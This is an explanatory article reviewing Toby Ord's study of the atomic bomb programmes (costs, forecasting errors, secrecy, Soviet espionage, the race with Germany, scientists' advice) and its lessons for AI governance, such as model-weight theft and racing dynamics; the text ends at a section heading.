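# Toby Ord's "Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb" and its use in debates about advanced AI

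## What is the report, and what does it say it took to build the bomb?

Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* is a 46-page study of how five countries tried to build a nuclear weapon during the Second World War. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published it in November 2022. Ord is an Oxford philosopher and the author of *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. He wrote the study for people who work on what he calls transformative technologies, meaning those that change the shape of human affairs. His candidates are artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Nobody can yet study how those turn out, so he offers the bomb as a reference case. The people building it knew in advance how much it would matter, and historians have since examined their records closely.

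Ord drafted the report around 2016, several years before it was published, so his remarks about AI come from before the era of large language models. He gives costs in 2016 dollars and cites web pages that he accessed between January and March 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists a completed working draft with the same title as forthcoming in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Ord worked at the institute, an Oxford group that studied large-scale risks and closed in April 2024, as Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy*. Others who worried about AI were reading nuclear history at about the same time. *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented Katja Grace's case study of the physicist Leo Szilard, which Ord cites.

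Ord did no archival work. About half of his 126 footnotes cite two books by the historian Richard Rhodes, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) and *Dark Sun* (1995), and the money figures come mostly from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Where Rhodes is wrong or contested, Ord's report usually has the same problem. Ord adds a comparison of the American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese programmes, which he treats as "something of a natural experiment" in which different countries got stuck at different points. The experiment is a loose one, because Britain and America pooled their work, the Soviets stole information from both, and only one programme produced a bomb before the war ended.

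### The physics and the main dates

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split in two, releasing energy and more neutrons. This is called fission. If the neutrons from each fission split more than one other nucleus on average, the number of fissions grows exponentially in a chain reaction. A small lump of material loses too many neutrons through its surface for this to happen. The smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction is called the critical mass.

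Natural uranium is a poor explosive because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the variety (isotope) that a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers have to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight. The alternative is to make plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Inside a nuclear reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to cause fission.

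| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn discovers fission in Germany; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explain it |
| Spring 1939 | A Paris team publishes evidence that a chain reaction is possible; Germany starts a secret project |
| October 1939 | The US sets up a small Uranium Committee after a letter from Albert Einstein and Szilard |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, write a memorandum on a uranium-235 bomb |
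| Early 1941 | A US team isolates plutonium |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee reports that a uranium bomb is practical |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes over the American work |
| July 1945 | The US tests a plutonium device in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The US drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki |

Ord uses "the US programme" for all six and a half years of American work, and "the Manhattan Project" only for the three years after Groves arrived.

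### Six routes to a bomb

The centrepiece of the study is a diagram of everything a country needed to build the bomb. A country had to complete every box in a vertical stack, but only one box in a horizontal row. The top-level stack has three parts: the basic concepts, major political commitment, and the development of the bomb itself. The last part divides into a uranium-235 branch and a plutonium branch.

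Ord also grades the difficulty of each step. An easy step is one that almost every major power managed in under a year, and a medium step is one where some powers failed or lost years. A hard step took a concerted effort of about a year by the best people in the world. The extreme grade covers both many years of worldwide scientific enquiry and the largest industrial project ever undertaken. He set the grades by judgement, looking at how long each step took and how many programmes failed at it.

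Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 but took four years to recognise fission. Within about a week of that discovery, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw that a chain reaction might be possible. The American government was slow to commit. In Ord's account, a badly run committee lost three years, and its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed the MAUD report away until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask what had become of it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a less dramatic version, in which the senior science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant received a draft of the report in July 1941 and "immediately went to work".

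The next step was the idea of a plutonium bomb, which American scientists worked out on paper in May 1940, before anyone had isolated the element. They needed an efficient reactor layout, and Szilard had already found one in July 1939, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice through the moderator. They needed to know that graphite would work as the moderator, and then to obtain about 2,000 tonnes of it at unusual purity, along with about 500 tonnes of natural uranium. They also had to build and run the reactors, and extract the plutonium in a plant so radioactive that staff operated it remotely, using early closed-circuit television.

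The last step was building the weapon. A simple bomb works like a gun, firing one piece of material into another. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity, plutonium-240, that sets off the reaction too early and makes a gun-type bomb fizzle. The solution was implosion, in which shaped explosive charges crush a ball of plutonium. Ord considers this exceptionally difficult and doubts it could have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He adds that the Americans might well have dropped plutonium altogether if they had foreseen the impurity problem earlier.

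The uranium branch is conceptually simpler. A country had to realise that the bomb must run on fast neutrons, obtain natural uranium, separate out the uranium-235, and build a gun-type weapon. Ord lists four methods of separation: centrifuges, electromagnets, gaseous diffusion (forcing uranium gas through fine barriers) and thermal diffusion. The plutonium branch has two kinds of reactor, so the diagram contains six complete routes to a bomb. In practice there were five, because thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium to weapons grade.

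The diagram leaves out the order of events and any help one branch gave another. Ord points out that reactor experiments also improved scientists' understanding of uranium for the other bomb. The grades are also somewhat uncertain because they rest partly on which programmes failed, and with only five programmes, one unlucky measurement can make an easy step look harder.

### Money, labour and talent

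By Ord's count, the US programme spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. This equalled nine days of American war spending, and the army spent nearly three times as much on clothing. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Elsewhere in the study, Ord puts the peak at "about a two-thousandth of GDP", which is eight times smaller. This looks like a slip, because he also reports that 51% of the spending came in 1944 and that the total was worth 0.75% of a year's GDP, which gives a peak of roughly 0.4%.

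Construction took about two thirds of the project's money and labour. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site with the uranium separation plants, accounted for 60% of the cost, and the plutonium works at Hanford for 20%. The workforce peaked in June 1944 at just over 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand Americans. Conditions were bad and turnover was high, so around 500,000 people worked on the project in total. The three years of major commitment cost more than 100 times as much as the previous three years, which had cost $15 million.

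Scientific work, both theoretical and practical, took only 8% of the budget, but Ord warns against treating that share as a measure of its importance. He distinguishes "insight", which is sudden progress by highly talented people, from "grind", which is steady progress that a government can buy with money and less skilled labour. Scientists were cheap to hire but scarce, and no country could have trained many more elite physicists before the war ended. An estimate Ord obtained from the Atomic Heritage Foundation puts the number of scientists involved at 6,000 to 10,000. The uranium bomb required mostly grind, while the plutonium bomb depended much more on insight. The uranium process cost about three times as much as the plutonium process and yielded fewer bombs.

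This helps explain why the Americans could pursue both bombs and several separation methods at once. Time was scarcer than money, and scientists could move to the plutonium problem while the uranium plants ran. A programme with a tight budget, or one where every branch needed the same few experts, could not easily do the same.

### How good were the early estimates?

The cost of a uranium bomb depends on the critical mass multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram, and in 1939 nobody knew either number. Francis Perrin in Paris published a critical mass estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons if the uranium was surrounded by material that reflected neutrons back. Less than a year later, the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) put it at about one pound and described the cost of production as "certainly not prohibitive".

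The MAUD report contained the first detailed plan for the bomb. The table compares its forecasts with the American outcome, using Ord's figures for the forecasts except the forecast date, which comes from the MAUD Committee (1941).

| | Forecast, 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 plant | $20 million | at least $870 million |
| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |
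| Uranium-235 per bomb | 10 kg | about 51 kg |
| Energy released, in tons of TNT | 3,600 | about 13,000 |
| Material for the first bomb | end of 1943 | summer 1945 |

The physics was good enough to plan with. The Hiroshima bomb held far more uranium than it needed, so the difference between the estimated and actual weights overstates the error. The cost estimates were too low by a factor of more than 40 for the plant and about 70 for running it.

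Ord describes the proposed plant as making ten bombs a year, but the MAUD Committee wrote of one kilogram of uranium-235 a day, or three bombs a month. By the end of the war, the American plants were producing roughly 300 kg a year, enough for one large bomb every two months. That is close to the output the committee had in mind, so the factor of 40 compares plants of similar capacity. Part of the overrun came from American haste, since the US built several kinds of separation plant at once, but the gaseous diffusion plant alone, the type the British had recommended, cost over 20 times their figure. The operating estimate looks better per kilogram, as Ord notes, because each American bomb used about five times as much uranium as the British had planned. That brings the factor of 70 down to about 14.

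The bomb does not seem to have gone ahead only because its advocates underestimated its cost. A November 1941 report by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences was, according to Atomic Archive's *The British Mission*, less optimistic than the British about the bomb's power, its cost and the time it would take. President Roosevelt ordered an all-out programme on the basis of that report. The committee correctly expected the work to take three or four years, but its estimate of $50 million to $100 million for a separation plant was still far too low.

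Ord thinks forecasting improved greatly once the Manhattan Project was under way. He finds it remarkable that two such different bombs were ready within three days of each other, and credits accurate timetabling as well as luck. A progress report, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, partly supports him. In it, Groves predicted that there would be enough plutonium for a test in early July 1945, and the test took place on 16 July. But he also admitted that the project would not have an implosion bomb by late spring, as earlier hoped. The three days are also the gap between the dates on which the US dropped the bombs, which is only an indirect measure of how close together the two branches of the project finished their work.

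### Assumptions that nobody rechecked

Several programmes lost years on steps that were not very hard. Ord attributes these delays to early mistakes that everyone built on and nobody went back to check.

Reactor layout is the clearest case. The obvious design mixes uranium and moderator evenly, but it cannot sustain a reaction without enriched uranium. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures, worked out in 1940 that these would fail, and so believed reactors were out of reach. When they learned through espionage in 1943 that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they thought of the lattice almost immediately. The Germans ran most of their experiments with layers, which were better than a mixture but worse than a lattice. The Americans likewise considered only slow-neutron bombs for two years, until the British told them that these would fizzle.

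The American and Soviet centrifuge teams made the mistake of settling early on a basic design and adjusting it instead of rethinking it. After the war, small teams in both countries made centrifuges work using engineering techniques that already existed, and these centrifuges were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord, drawing on a 2012 history by R. Scott Kemp, concludes that centrifuges were feasible during the war. Trying every approach at once protected the Americans against many errors, including the MAUD report's dismissal of plutonium, but it did not help once they had ruled out an approach.

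Graphite is the best-known example. According to Ord, British and German scientists both mismeasured how well it worked as a moderator, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out. The Americans corrected the British mistake, but the Germans never found theirs and relied on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

The effect of that error on the German programme is harder to judge, and Ord's evidence is mixed. Heavy water was a workable alternative that needed far less uranium, and a German lattice reactor using it came very close to a self-sustaining reaction in February 1945. Soviet scientists had published accurate graphite measurements in a leading American journal in 1940, but the Germans seem to have missed them. The German programme also had too few exceptional scientists and lost official priority in 1942. Ord's account suggests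 that the graphite error was a real handicap, but it doesn't show that a correct measurement would have given Germany a bomb.

### Where Ord thinks the comparison fails

Ord's first page lists the main differences between developing the bomb and developing AI. The world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote, and the new technologies are not weapons, so he hoped the same arms-race dynamic would not appear. He expected more companies and perhaps open academic efforts in place of competing national programmes. Chance also played a large part in the bomb's development, and events might have turned out differently if history were repeated. He asks readers to treat the bomb's history "not as a map" but as another traveller's account of a nearby land.

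At the end, Ord warns against fitting conclusions too closely to one case and suggests also looking at the space race, radar, wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park and the sequencing of the human genome. A new technology might also arrive much less dramatically, as the green revolution in farming did, or through many small and scattered advances, as in semiconductors.

These concessions weaken some of his findings more than others. The pattern of spending depended on a government at war that could pay for every option at once, and a company answerable to investors may not be able to do that. The trouble with graphite and centrifuges had little to do with the war, and any research group that stops testing its early results could run into the same trouble.

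## Did secrecy work, and was the race with Germany a mistake?

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He told few people, and in 1936 he gave his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Ord finds that the patent made almost no difference. In early 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish their work on chain reactions. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. That March they voted on the matter with Edward Teller, and Fermi, outvoted two to one, agreed not to publish. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway. By the end of April the *New York Times* had written about uranium explosions and the Germans had held a secret meeting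 on fission.

Szilard had more success after that, persuading Fermi to withhold his measurements of graphite and, in May 1940, the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on what we now call plutonium. Ord thinks the silence about graphite probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, and that Turner's paper, if published, might have led other countries to the plutonium bomb.

More recent research makes both effects look smaller. In June 1940 an American journal published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Ord believes the countries that could have used this paper didn't notice it at the time. But Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, report that German physicists read it that same month and realized from it that the next element would be long-lived enough for a bomb. The German army's weapons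 office then did nothing about plutonium for at least a year and a half. Popp and colleagues also consider the German graphite measurement correct for the impure graphite Germany had. Fermi's figure might still have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite, so Szilard's silence may have helped, but the case for this is weaker than Ord suggests.

Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who worked out that the Americans must be building a bomb when the names of leading physicists and chemists vanished from the journals. Ord dates this to 1940, though the best-known episode came in early 1942, when the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the gap and wrote to Stalin. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided revealing the project this way.

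A similar thing happened with the Smyth Report, the official account of the project that the US government released within days of the Nagasaki bombing. Groves wanted the report to make clear what his scientists could discuss after the war and what they could be imprisoned for disclosing. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium, but left out implosion. The first printing included a sentence about "poisoning", the absorption of neutrons by fission products, which had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Officials cut the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the cut, and restored the sentence in their translation.

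### Why feasibility was the main secret

Groves worried most about leaks of technical details. His critics objected that the general outline would save a rival more time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on the work of the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks the critics were closer to the truth. The most valuable part of the outline was the fact that a bomb could be built.

Before 1945 no government could be sure whether a bomb would take years or decades to build, or how much it would cost. Ord compares the decision to pursue one to an auction in which every bidder pays but only a high enough bid wins anything, so a government that spent too little would lose whatever it had spent.

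An invented example shows how valuable it is to know that a bomb can be built. Suppose a government values a bomb at $10 billion and expects a programme to cost $2 billion, and its advisers put the chance of success at 10%. The expected benefit is $1 billion, half the cost, so the government stays out. Then another country explodes a bomb, and the advisers raise the chance to 80%. The expected benefit is now $8 billion, $6 billion more than the cost, although the government has learned nothing new about how to build the weapon. Before the explosion, stolen blueprints that halved the cost would have saved $1 billion, only enough for the programme to break even.

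According to Ord, the Soviet Union expanded its atomic programme in 1942, after spies had reported that several countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima. The Federation of American Scientists has argued that the Manhattan Project's physicists knew the Soviets would get a bomb once the bomb's existence became public, with or without spies. If so, the project's most important secret was that the bomb existed, and this could stay secret only until someone used it.

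### What the Soviets stole

The Soviets already had large spy networks in Britain and America, with many spies recruited from communist circles. These spies eventually supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material. Spying was easier to justify because the Soviet Union was then an ally, and the Soviets called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease", after the American aid programme. The table shows how long some of the main secrets lasted, calculated from Ord's dates.

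| Secret | Allied date | Reached the Soviets | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the MAUD report | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| Reactors can run on natural uranium | late 1942 (first working reactor) | March 1943 | about 3 months |
| Plutonium could fuel a bomb | May 1940 (theory) | March 1943 | 34 months |
| Very detailed implosion design | July 1945 (test) | October 1945 | 3 months |

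Some of these dates are doubtful. In his timeline, Ord writes that the Soviets first heard in March 1945 that implosion might be useful, but in his list of spies he writes that Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, described the implosion bomb to them in detail in October 1944.

Another problem with the list is that it includes "Perseus", an unknown physicist who supposedly passed on summaries of 237 secret papers in 1943. Live Science reports that an extra Los Alamos spy, proposed in the early 1990s based on KGB officers' memoirs, turned out in 1995 to be Russian misinformation meant to protect a real agent. That spy was Perseus, so historians had discredited the story some twenty years before Ord drafted his report. The papers may have been genuine, in which case someone else passed them on.

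Ord's list also lacks Oscar Seborer, whom *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified as a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, alongside Hall, Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) disputes the suggestion that Seborer did the most damage of the four. Ord could not have known about Seborer when drafting the report. But it took more than 70 years for the public to learn of this spy in a closely guarded wartime laboratory, and until 1995 the public knew of only two of the four.

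Ord gives the common estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. The historian David Holloway thought they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that it saved them two to three years, since they tested one in August 1949. Gordin isn't sure they saved any time, because they checked everything so laboriously, though he accepts that they avoided a great deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reasonably replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. It adds that even a small gain could matter. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans.

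### Would AI secrets leak as fast?

Ord concludes from the spying on the Manhattan Project that AI safety research has to happen alongside the rest of the research. Some people had suggested building powerful AI first and working out safety and control just before it reached general intelligence. Ord replies that even if a group had security as good as Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak in roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety.

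He doesn't explain how he got that range. Three of the delays in the table fit it, but the one for plutonium doesn't. The length of the delay also depends on which event it is measured from. If it is measured from Szilard's reactor design of July 1939 instead of the first working reactor, the Soviets were more than three and a half years late.

A bigger difficulty is that a rival can have the idea and still be far behind. The Soviets had a summary of the MAUD report within two months and a detailed implosion design within three, but they tested their first bomb four years after the Americans. They first had to find uranium, build reactors and train an industrial workforce. The gap was much shorter for the fusion bomb, by which time they had the factories. By Ord's dates, the US tested one in 1952 and the Soviets in 1953 (or 1955, on a stricter definition).

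In AI, computing power takes the place of the factories. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying matters less if the "scaling hypothesis" is true, meaning that existing methods will produce transformative AI once models are large enough. A thief who steals the idea would still need the chips. But good information can also reduce the need for scarce materials. The Americans and British had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and the Soviets got around this partly by learning about plutonium, which they could make from the low-grade ore they had. Stealing a more efficient training method would likewise reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

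AI models can also be copied in a way that had no equivalent in the 1940s. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies them has the finished product. They still need computers to run it, but they avoid the enormous cost of training it. AI Frontiers' May 2025 article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The top level is meant to stop state hacking groups with 1,000 or more staff. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be certain that attackers could not extract its weights.

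A company can lose part of its lead without any break-in if a rival uses distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. That gap is near the short end of Ord's range, but it is weak evidence for his argument. DeepSeek's researchers could have made much of the progress themselves, and OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible.

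Ord acknowledges that the Soviet success at spying may have been unusual, because few countries have sympathisers in every good university, but he guesses that spying will stay effective. He also suggests that a belief in open technology could lead people to leak. Staff at AI companies may also have more ordinary motives, such as money or loyalty to another country, and they face lighter penalties than wartime spies did. AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so a project that screened them out to prevent spying would lose a great deal of talent. During the Cold War, the US deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions, and he went on to build China's missiles.

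Ord's practical advice still seems right. A developer that postpones its safety work is relying on a lead that a single theft could remove, and the Seborer case suggests that the developer might not find out about the theft. The estimate of two months to two years adds little to that argument, and it shouldn't be used to forecast how far behind a rival will be.

### What the Allies knew about Germany

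Manhattan Project secrecy was meant above all to stop Germany. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Wellerstein looked into whether it had worked and found almost nothing published on the question. He warned that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence either way. Popp and colleagues think German intelligence knew nothing of the American effort, even though contractors interviewed about 400,000 people for jobs at one Oak Ridge plant alone.

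German and American physicists were roughly level in mid-1942, when both measured a net gain of neutrons in experimental reactors. Only the Americans then scaled up. The German army had orders to drop research that would not help in the war, and it handed the project to a civilian council. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that a bomb was not worth pursuing. Popp and colleagues put the whole German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

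Ord argues that Germany had the industrial strength for a bomb because it spent more on the V-2 than America did on the Manhattan Project. This looks wrong in absolute terms, since the V-2's cost of 2 billion marks was about $800 million at the 1940 exchange rate used by Popp and colleagues, less than half the American figure. But they think the two projects were a similar burden on their economies, so the comparison still gives Ord's argument some support. They think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and that a few plutonium bombs were barely conceivable if an all-out effort had begun by mid-1940. They conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. The historian Mark Walker thinks German scientists did as much as they could with what they had, but he agrees that the state never attempted the industrial work.

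The Allies could have learned some of this earlier. German physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Rudolf Peierls read the journals in Britain and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. His colleague Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviets, was similarly unworried. In March 1944 Oppenheimer read a German paper on uranium that suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that it could be a deception.

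Ord is puzzled that the Allies spied so little on the German programme, the one they feared most, when they went to such lengths to sabotage its heavy water. The US set up its first scientific intelligence effort in the summer of 1942, according to War on the Rocks, but it made little progress until Groves took it over in September 1943. It became the Alsos Mission, which followed the invading armies and looked for German laboratories. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

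### Would better information have slowed the race?

Better information about the rival's programme might have helped, but Ord thinks it could also have made things worse. Countries in a race tend to speed up when they learn that a rival is close and slow down when they learn that it is far behind. If American scientists had learned in 1942 that Germany was giving up, some might have stopped work. If the Germans had learned how serious the Americans were, they would very likely have expanded their programme.

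In their 2013 model *Racing to the Precipice*, which Ord cites, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave one reason why more information could be dangerous. Each team chooses how much of its capability to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and its safety level *s*, between 0 and 1, is its chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity *e* measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

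Suppose two teams can see each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses a safety level *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. If the enmity between the teams is *e*, the follower values letting the leader win at (1 − *e*)*s*. It gains from undercutting the leader if *s* − *d* is greater than this, which is true whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. So the leader can't choose a safety level above *d*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of avoiding disaster is only 30%. Halving the enmity raises it to 60%. When the teams can't see each other's progress, they can't calculate so precisely, and the model generally gives a lower risk.

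By this logic, spying is dangerous because it shrinks the lead, reveals how close the race is and creates hostility. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, however, a close race can sometimes be safer, because a hostile team that is far behind may decide that its only hope is to ignore safety. Enmity increases the danger in both models.

In 1942 and 1943, knowing very little about the German programme alarmed scientists in the American project rather than calming them. After the first American reactor worked, they realised that reactors could make radioactive poisons. They feared that Germany had reached this point years before and might be storing material to contaminate Allied food. By mid-1943 some of the project's best physicists had started on a radioactive weapon of their own, working out which isotopes would be easiest to produce and would lodge most readily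 in human organs. They stopped when further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to use such a weapon. These scientists assumed the worst, whereas the teams in the 2013 model make sensible guesses about rivals they can't see.

### Starting the race and staying in it

Ord thinks that, given what people knew at the time, trying to get the bomb before Germany was a reasonable way to prevent Hitler from being the only one to have it. He also thinks the attempt had somewhat predictable drawbacks, because signs of American work slightly sped up the German programme and so probably made a German bomb more likely. He gives no source for that effect, and it is hard to reconcile with how little the Germans seem to have known about the American work.

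Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, went further in 2022. He argued that the race was a mistake because no enemy had a serious programme, and that it mainly brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He suggests that countries might have agreed on controls more easily if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. He sees the same error in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range missiles, though a 1961 estimate put the number at four. He advises people working on AI to make sure that a rival is racing before they join a race themselves.

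Einstein's regret is often used to support this view. He said after the war that he "would have done nothing" had he known that the Germans would fail. But nobody could have known that in 1939. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew, so he and Ord disagree less than it first appears. Belfield's picture of a world with a later bomb is also quite speculative, since the Soviets might have built one first. American intelligence could underestimate a rival as well as overestimate one, and the Soviet test of 1949 came years before most officials expected it.

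The case for starting the Allied bomb project is strong. Germans had discovered fission, the German army had a secret project, and plutonium gave it a possible route to a bomb from mid-1940. The early research also cost little compared with the later work.

How the Allies carried on after 1942 is harder to defend. They committed to an enormous programme just as Germany was backing away from one, and for about a year nobody seriously tried to find out what Germany was doing. A better intelligence effort would have cost very little next to a $2 billion project. It might not have been conclusive, since Oppenheimer was right that published papers could be a trick, but the Allies had good reason to try much harder than they did.

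By then Germany was no longer the only consideration. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, describes a meeting in May 1943 at which the committee in charge of the project discussed where to use the first bomb. Most of those present favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. The discussion was early and speculative, and in August the same committee was still worried that Germany might get a bomb first. But Makhijani found no sign of a plan to use the weapon on Germany. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said he was amazed when Makhijani told him this.

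Goudsmit's findings in late 1944 removed the original reason for the project, but it continued unchanged. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left that December because Germany was no longer a nuclear threat, and officials forbade him to discuss his reasons with colleagues. Most of the others stayed, some because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Officials were also nervous about Congress. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". After Germany surrendered in May, the only wartime reason left to finish the bomb was the war against Japan, which was not why most of the scientists had joined.

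## How much influence did the scientists have, and how well did they check the risk of igniting the atmosphere?

Scientists persuaded the British and American governments to start work on the bomb, but they had far less say over what those governments did with it. When Vannevar Bush took the MAUD findings to Roosevelt in 1941, he mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt instead gave nuclear policy to a small political committee, and Bush told the physicists to build the bomb and leave policy alone. Bush's diaries show that he did this partly to silence two senior physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

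Ord calls this ban a large mistake, because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking about what the bomb would mean. He thinks the government should have commissioned written advice from them, with no obligation to follow it. The ban did not last. By 1945, Lawrence and Compton were both on an official panel that advised on using the bomb.

### Bohr's plan to approach the Soviets

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr worried that the bomb would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. In 1944 he proposed that the Allies approach the Soviets before using it. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, quoted in *The atomic bomb* (2017), he argued that no government could be sure of the others' sincerity until they had all discussed what each would concede for a system of control. On this reasoning, the Allies would have learned something about Soviet sincerity even if the Soviets had refused.

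Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill, and that Churchill rejected the idea without considering it. The claim about Roosevelt is doubtful. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis examined the episode in a report on the atomic scientists, which Langosco (2022) reviewed in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*. In their account, Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed and that he expected Churchill to agree too. The next month Roosevelt hosted Churchill at his home in Hyde Park, New York, and they agreed in writing to keep the project secret, to go on developing nuclear weapons after the war, and to put Bohr under surveillance. Either Roosevelt changed his mind within weeks or he had only been polite to Bohr, so Churchill does not deserve all the blame for blocking the plan.

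Ord also argues that the plan had little downside, because Soviet spies already had access to the secrets. This argument is stronger for the proposal Burja and Lerangis describe, which was to tell the Soviets that the project existed, because Stalin already knew that. Ord describes bringing the Soviets in as full partners, which could have given them industrial methods as well as designs.

The benefits are uncertain too. Langosco cites a Future of Humanity Institute study that concluded international control in 1945 and 1946 would have required radically different historical circumstances. But that study covers the period after Hiroshima, whereas Bohr wanted talks to begin before anyone had used the bomb.

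### Advice on using the bomb

In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, asked its scientific panel whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. The panel consisted of Lawrence, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer. Ord reports that they considered many options and reluctantly concluded that none would work. Burja and Lerangis write more bluntly that the panel recommended immediate use against Japanese cities.

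Ord does not mention the Franck Report, the best-known argument for a demonstration. Seven scientists at Compton's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, finished it on 11 June. They proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of international observers, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. Ord also leaves out Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos. His account therefore understates the organised dissent and does not show that a scientist could leave the project.

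Not every scientist opposed using the bomb. Edward Teller suggested in early July that using it in war might show people how terrible it was and so make nuclear peace more likely. Most of his colleagues thought using it would set a dangerous precedent. Ord presumes that both effects were real and doesn't know which was stronger.

On 17 July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and to consider the danger of an arms race. Ord writes that the petition went through James Byrnes, the "soon-to-be secretary of state", who opposed it. This looks wrong, because Byrnes had taken that office on 3 July and was with Truman in Germany for the Potsdam conference. The petition instead went through the army, where Groves held it until 1 August before sending it to the office of the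 secretary of war. Truman probably never saw it.

Ord may have mixed this up with Szilard's visit to Byrnes in May. Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. The mistake matters because Groves ran the project that the petitioners were questioning, and their message had to pass through him. Szilard was also unlucky. That April he won approval to send a memorandum to Roosevelt, and within five minutes a colleague came in with the news that Roosevelt was dead.

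### Was "unconditional surrender" a slip?

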